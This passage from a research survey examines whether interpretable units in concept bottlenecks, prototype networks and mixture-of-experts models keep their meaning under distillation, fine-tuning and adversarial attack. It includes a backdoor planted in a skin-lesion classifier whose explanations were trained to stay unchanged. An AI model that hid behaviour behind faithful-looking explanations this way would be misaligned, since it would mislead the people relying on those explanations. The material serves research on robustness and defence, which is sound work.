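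They also found that instruction tuning moved an expert's weights by much less than the distance between the weights of experts that merging methods grouped together. This supports the view that fine-tuning doesn't renumber experts on a large scale, though a small change in weights can still alter what an expert does.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mosaic Pruning*, looked at specialization by subject. They cut Mixtral from 8 experts per layer to 4 in two ways. The first kept the experts that best reproduced each layer's output on general web text. The second grouped experts by the subjects they handled well and kept one from each group, along with some generalists. Routing heatmaps showed a few experts dominating every subject after the first method, and different experts active for different subjects after the second. On a set of programming problems, the first model scored 1.2% and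 the second scored 71.3%.

The heatmaps can't show whether the second method preserved existing specialization, because they don't include the original Mixtral, whose developers saw no obvious pattern by topic. The two methods also used different text to choose the experts, which may explain much of the gap. Lasby and colleagues found that choosing experts on general web text instead of code can ruin a model's ability to write code, whatever the compression method.

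### Concepts copied from a vision-language model

An ordinary teacher can also train a readable student. When nobody has annotated the concepts for a bottleneck, developers often take the labels from a vision-language model, which connects images with text. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (*Machine Learning*, 2026), Debole and colleagues warn that this may pass the teacher's defects on to the student. They compared these students with a bottleneck trained on human annotations, using the same list of concepts throughout.

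The researchers first checked the teachers' labels. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from text descriptions, had an average precision (how often its labels are right) of 0.97 and a recall (how many true cases it finds) of 0.90 on birds. On photographs of faces, its precision was 0.56 and its recall 0.54. On artificial images of colored shapes, its precision was only 0.18, perhaps because such images were rare in its training data.

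To measure leakage in the students, Debole and colleagues ranked the concepts from least to most correlated with the answer. They trained a simple classifier on the first concept, then on the first two, and so on, once with the student's concept values and once with the true ones. Leakage is the average gain in score from using the student's values instead of the true ones, divided by the largest average gain possible. For example, if the true values score 0.5 and then 0.7, and the student's values score 0.8 both times, the average gain is 0.2 out of a possible 0.4, so leakage is 0.5. Another measure, disentanglement, is 1 if each unit carries information about only one concept.

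| Images and source of concept labels | Task score (F1) | Concept AUC | Leakage | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, people | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Faces, LLaVA | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| Faces, Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Birds, people | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Birds, LLaVA | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Birds, Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

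On faces, the students predicted gender at least as well as the human-labeled bottleneck, but their concepts were much worse. The Grounding DINO student's concepts were fairly accurate on birds, where its teacher's labels were good, but poor on faces, where the labels were not good. The human-labeled bottleneck's concept AUC was also lower on faces than on birds, but the drop was much smaller.

The low leakage figures on birds are not very reassuring, because leakage can do little to help models on that data. The figures on faces also call for caution, because the prompt LLaVA answered for each image seems to have included the image's class. On faces the class is the gender, so the concept labels may have contained the answer from the start.

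The teachers in this study are older models, and newer ones may label images more accurately. But Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) report in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* that even moderate noise in concept labels reduces accuracy, interpretability and the effect of interventions. Most of the lost performance comes from a subset of concepts that are susceptible to noise, so an owner should check a teacher's labels concept by concept.

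A teacher can also supply class scores instead of concept labels. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) trains a bottleneck's head to match the scores of an ordinary linear classifier, which has no named concepts to pass on. This makes the bottleneck more accurate. But if the student's concept layer is also linear, the head can match the teacher by undoing that layer, as it can with random concepts, so the paper makes the concept layer nonlinear.

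### Matching the parts as well as the outputs

When the teacher and student have similar parts, the loss can reward the student's parts for working like the corresponding ones in the teacher. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) added such a term for circuits in language models. Its students did better than those trained on outputs alone, and their internal mechanisms were closer to the teacher's. Roles can therefore carry over when the training objective includes them. Showing that labels also carry over requires a separate test, such as disabling the matched components, because training directly rewarded the similarity.

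Indiscriminately copying a teacher's internal states can make the student less accurate. When Kim and colleagues also trained their dense student to match the MoE teacher's hidden states, its average accuracy fell by 1.9 points.

*Teacher-Guided Routing for Sparse Vision Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) trains an MoE student's router to imitate a second router, attached to a dense teacher and trained to make balanced, confident choices. The dense teacher has no experts, so it has no expert roles to transfer. Even with an MoE teacher, copying the routing would preserve only which tokens go to which expert. A student's "Python expert" could receive all the Python and still process it differently from the teacher's, unless the loss also compared the experts' outputs.

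Copying concept values can instead preserve too much. In the earlier knee example, the detector scored a spur 0.95 if the joint space had narrowed and 0.75 if it had not. A student that learns to reproduce those values also learns the leak. Rounding both targets to 1 would remove the leak from the labels, though the student's own probabilities could still come to reveal the narrowing.

The most useful experiment would be to distill a labeled MoE model into a smaller MoE model twice, once on outputs alone and once on routing and expert outputs as well. Researchers could then match each student's experts to the teacher's by what they do, and score the teacher's expert descriptions on both students. For concept bottlenecks, they could make the same interventions on the teacher and each student and check whether the answers change in the same way.

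## Can adversarial inputs break the link between a concept and its name?

Fine-tuning and distillation change a model's weights. A person with no access to the weights can still make a concept unit wrong by altering the image it receives. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually too small for people to notice, that someone has calculated to make a model go wrong. Researchers write the altered image as x + δ and limit how far each pixel value can move:

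max |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

A common limit on the change to each pixel is ε = 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Researchers often use projected gradient descent to find the perturbation δ. They calculate whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the model's error, change each pixel slightly in that direction, trim any change beyond the limit, and repeat.

Small changes to pixels can have a large effect because an image has so many of them. Suppose the raw value of a "bone spur" unit is a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, each with a weight of 0.001 or −0.001. If every pixel changes by 8/255 (about 0.031) in the direction that lowers the sum, the raw value falls by 150,000 × 0.001 × 0.031, or about 4.7. If the raw value started at 2.2, it ends at −2.5, and the probability that a sigmoid computes from it falls from 90% to 8%.

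### Changing the concepts but not the answer

*Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) looks for perturbations that change the concepts a bottleneck model detects without changing its answer. The erasure attack removes a concept the model detected, the introduction attack adds concepts it did not detect, and the confounding attack does both. These attacks are possible because an answer usually depends on many concepts. If one bird species leads the next by 3 points and "black wing" accounts for 0.5 of that lead, erasing "black wing" leaves the species 2.5 points ahead. An attack on a knee X-ray could add severe bone spurs to the model's findings without changing the arthritis grade, and a doctor might then treat a problem that doesn't exist.

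The table shows the share of concepts that the erasure attack removed. For knees, where the concepts are grades, a concept counted as erased if its value changed by more than 2. Hybrid training updates only the detector for the first half of training and the whole model for the second half.

| Training | Digits | Birds | Knees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
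| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% |
| Joint, with adversarial training | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Hybrid, with adversarial training | 18% | 23% | 1% |

A standard attack, which did not target the concepts, erased at most 4% of them, so an ordinary robustness test could miss this weakness.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training makes concepts easier to attack, because the task loss can tie them to features that merely correlate with the answer. The erasure results fit this, but the confounding results on knees do not. In the knee results, the attack moved the sequential model's concepts by 1.06 on average and the joint model's by 0.57. Keeping the task loss away from the detector therefore does not reliably protect the concepts.

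### Changing the answer through the concepts

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) distinguishes perturbations of the input from perturbations of the concept values themselves. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, mainly measures the second kind, asking how far the concept values must move before the head picks another class. With a linear head, the distance from the true class y to another class t is

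[(w_y − w_t)·c + b_y − b_t] / ‖w_y − w_t‖,

where c holds the concept values, and w and b are the head's weights and constants for each class. The smallest such distance over all other classes is the minimal perturbation norm, and 1 divided by it is the attackability score.

For example, suppose two concepts have values 0.9 and 0.2, the two classes' weights differ by (2, −2), and the constants are zero. The true class leads by 2 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.4. Dividing by the length of (2, −2), about 2.83, gives a distance of about 0.5 and an attackability of about 2. The classes tie if both concepts move to 0.55.

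Sridhar's defense, SPECTRA, adds a term to the training loss that rewards large distances, with a strength λₛ. The experiments used 15 of the 200 species in the standard bird dataset, CUB, and 312 concepts:

| Strength λₛ | Relative perturbation norm | Attackability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defense) | 0.46 | 2.20 | 72.2% |
| 0.004 | 0.58 | 1.74 | 77.3% |
| 0.079 | 1.97 | 0.51 | 70.7% |
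| 0.083 | 14.3 | 0.07 | 70.2% |
| 0.1 | about 4,250 | below 0.001 | 61.6% |
| 1 | about 37 million | below 0.001 | 46.0% |

The paper's abstract reports a norm above 4,200 and an accuracy loss of at most 2.2%, but these figures come from different settings. At the setting that produced the norm of about 4,250, accuracy fell by 10.6 points. At the setting Sridhar recommends, 0.083, accuracy fell by 2 points and the norm rose to 14.3. Accuracy at that setting was 7 points below that of the most accurate model in the table.

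The largest norms also can't be literal distances between concept values. Each of the 312 values lies between 0 and 1, so two sets of values can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. Replacing one bird's concept values with those of a bird that the model assigns to another species would change the answer without exceeding that distance. Sridhar doesn't say what the "relative" norm is relative to. The attack algorithm may also inflate the norm, because it solves for a point where every other class scores below the target by the same tiny amount, and that point can be much farther away than the nearest one that changes the answer.

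Even if the increase were measured correctly, the defense could make a model resist true corrections as well as false concepts. Correcting one concept from 0 to 1 moves the concept values by a distance of 1, and correcting m concepts moves them by √m. If changing the answer took a distance of 14.3, a user would have to correct at least 205 of the 312 concepts. Sridhar reports no interventions that would rule out this problem. The added term also doesn't train the detector directly, since it depends only on the annotated concepts and the head.

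The evidence that the defense also protects against altered pixels is weaker than the paper suggests. Sridhar presents a theorem that a larger move in concept space always requires a larger change in the image. The theorem fails if some concepts are more sensitive to pixel changes than others. Suppose one concept moves 10 times as far as the pixel change and another moves exactly as far. Moving the first by 2 then takes a pixel change of 0.2, while moving the second by 1 takes a pixel change of 1. The only direct evidence is two altered photographs on which the defended model kept its answer. The defense needs an independent test because the paper has one author, uses one dataset and reports no error ranges. Sridhar calls the work the first systematic study of concept-level attacks, but Sinha and colleagues had already made a similar claim about theirs.

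### Changing the answer while the concepts look the same

*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (Opsahl and Antun, 2024) reports a third kind of failure, in which altering an image changes the answer without switching any concept between yes and no. At each step, the attack cancelled or reversed pixel changes that nearly switched a concept. It worked on 57.4% of bird photographs, compared with 16.2% for a standard attack, and on 26.6% to 35.5% of artificial images of colored shapes.

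These attacks work because the head receives each concept's exact value, which is also what allows leakage. A concept can fall from 0.95 to 0.55 and still count as a yes, but the head's input changes. A hard bottleneck would block these attacks completely, because it would round both values to 1. The figure for birds also comes from a model that predicts concepts poorly. It got 15 or more of the 112 concepts wrong on about half the photographs, which Opsahl and Antun compare to random guessing.

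### When the labels are pictures

Prototype networks use pictures as labels. ProtoPNet, for example, stores internal representations of patches from training photographs, compares them with patches of a new image, and classifies the image by the matches. A person can read the result as "this looks like that", for instance that the bird's head looks like the head of a known cardinal.

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that a network can match patches that don't look alike to people. With pixel changes of at most 8/255, they made a network match a stored patch showing a bird's head to another bird's stomach, while still predicting the correct species. In each of 200 correctly classified photographs, they tried to move each of the five strongest matches to another part of the image. They succeeded with at least one match in 99.5% of the photographs.

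The explanations can also mislead without an attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues applied JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces, to the training photographs of half the species. The network then correctly identified the species in 80.2% of test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but in only 44.8% of the originals. It had learned to use the traces to identify species, but its explanations showed matching bird parts. Compressing training photographs at random raised accuracy on the originals to 76.3%.

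After fine-tuning, an image classifier can still compare images with its stored patches, called prototypes, even though those patches no longer explain anything to a person. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, replaced the prototypes of trained bird classifiers with patches from photographs of cars, then fine-tuned the models. Accuracy fell from 87.2% to 85.7% in one model, from 86.1% to 83.6% in another, and from 84.5% to 77.8% in the smallest. One model recognized a least auklet, a small seabird, partly because its eye matched a car's headlight.

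Baniecki and Biecek argue that concept bottlenecks resist this manipulation because human annotations define their concepts. They also hid a backdoor in a different prototype network that classified skin lesions, so that adding a small mark to an image changed the network's answer. In one version, the mark worked on 91.0% of images, while the network was trained to keep its explanations close to the original ones. They knew of no work on such backdoors in concept bottlenecks.

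### Does adversarial training make concepts more faithful?

Ordinary adversarial training trains a model only to give correct answers on altered inputs. Sinha and colleagues also train it to predict the correct concepts. They alter each training image to make its predicted concepts as wrong as possible, then train the model to give the original annotations. On birds, this raised the overlap between the concepts before and after a confounding attack from 0.20 in the joint model to 0.54 in the hybrid one, where 1 means identical sets. It helped less against introduction attacks, where the number of false concepts in the hybrid model fell only from 31% to 23% of the original number.

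A concept can become steadier without becoming more faithful. If a "blue crown" unit actually detects blue jays, as in the tests by Bader and colleagues, adversarial training could make it steadier but leave it just as wrong about a blue jay with a yellow crown. On knee X-rays, the confounding attack moved the adversarially trained hybrid model's concepts by only 0.0019 on average. This stability is useful only if the concepts are also accurate, because a unit that gave every X-ray the same value would not move at all.

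A better test would check both that a unit ignores imperceptible noise and that it responds when the crown really is yellow. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, come close to this with an image generator that has its own concept layer. They either adjusted the generator's starting numbers, which changed the image gradually, or changed its concepts before it produced the image. When they searched for the most damaging changes, a concept bottleneck was more robust than an ordinary classifier to changes in the starting numbers but less robust to changes in the concepts. They argue that such differences explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether bottlenecks are robust.

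But Zhang and colleagues count a changed answer as a failure even when the concepts have changed. If a bird's wings change color, a model that relies on wing color should sometimes change its answer, so part of the bottleneck's apparent weakness may come from units correctly tracking the concepts they are named after. The study also used generated images and bottlenecks added to frozen networks, and other bottlenecks may behave differently.

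Adversarial training can make a network much less accurate. When Hoffmann and colleagues applied ordinary adversarial training to two prototype networks, the success rate of their attack fell from 99.5% to 34.0% in one and from 93.0% to 27.0% in the other. Accuracy on unaltered photographs also fell, from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%, respectively. The test measured only whether the matches stayed in place, not whether the network had matched the right parts to begin with.

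### Experts and routers under attack

In a mixture-of-experts model, a perturbation can change which experts process an image. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022) reports that trained models' predictions stayed relatively stable even when the choice of experts changed significantly, and suggests that the experts were partly redundant. This redundancy helps keep the answer right but makes the routing a poor explanation, since two images that look the same to a person can go to different experts.

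*Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) tested image classifiers with four experts and found the experts far more vulnerable to attack than the router. Under attack, the experts' accuracy fell below 4% on one dataset and below 30% on another. Protecting the router once is also not enough. *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) found that a router's robustness does not automatically survive updates to the experts.

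*FaceMoE* (2026), which describes a face recognition model, concludes that its routing is stable because each of three experts kept close to a third of the work under attack. Equal shares don't establish this, because experts can exchange tokens without changing their shares. Comparing the experts chosen for each token before and after the attack would show whether the routing is stable. Stability also depends on the strength of the attack. In *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), the router of an adversarially trained model withstood a standard attack, but its routing collapsed under a stronger one.

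Adversarial training can also leave the experts without distinct roles, depending on how developers balance their use. In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers with each of two balancing losses. With the common switch loss, the router sent most images to very few experts. In three of the five model sizes, some of these experts resisted attacks better alone than the whole model did with its router. No specialized label can describe an expert that handles nearly every image, though it may be robust. The other loss, which rewards an even spread of the router's average weights, kept several experts active and made the models more robust in nearly all configurations.

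### Does knowledge stay in its module?

The most direct test of whether a module holds what its label says comes from language models. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model to keep its knowledge of biology in a small reserved part, then deleted that part. Fine-tuning to restore this knowledge took 350 steps to match an ordinary model. A model trained without articles on biology and related subjects also needed 350 steps, but a model treated with RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge after training, needed only 50. This suggests that little biology remained outside the reserved part. The model had only 254 million parameters, however, and they measured its knowledge only by how well it predicted text.

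Because they deleted the module first, this result doesn't show whether the module would keep its role if an owner fine-tuned the whole model. A more relevant measurement comes from a smaller bilingual model with a part reserved for Spanish. They calculated how Spanish text would change the weights if nothing confined the updates. Relative to the size of the weights, the changes were larger in the reserved part than in the rest of the model. Later training on Spanish might therefore mostly change the part already labeled for it, though they measured individual updates, not a full fine-tuning run.
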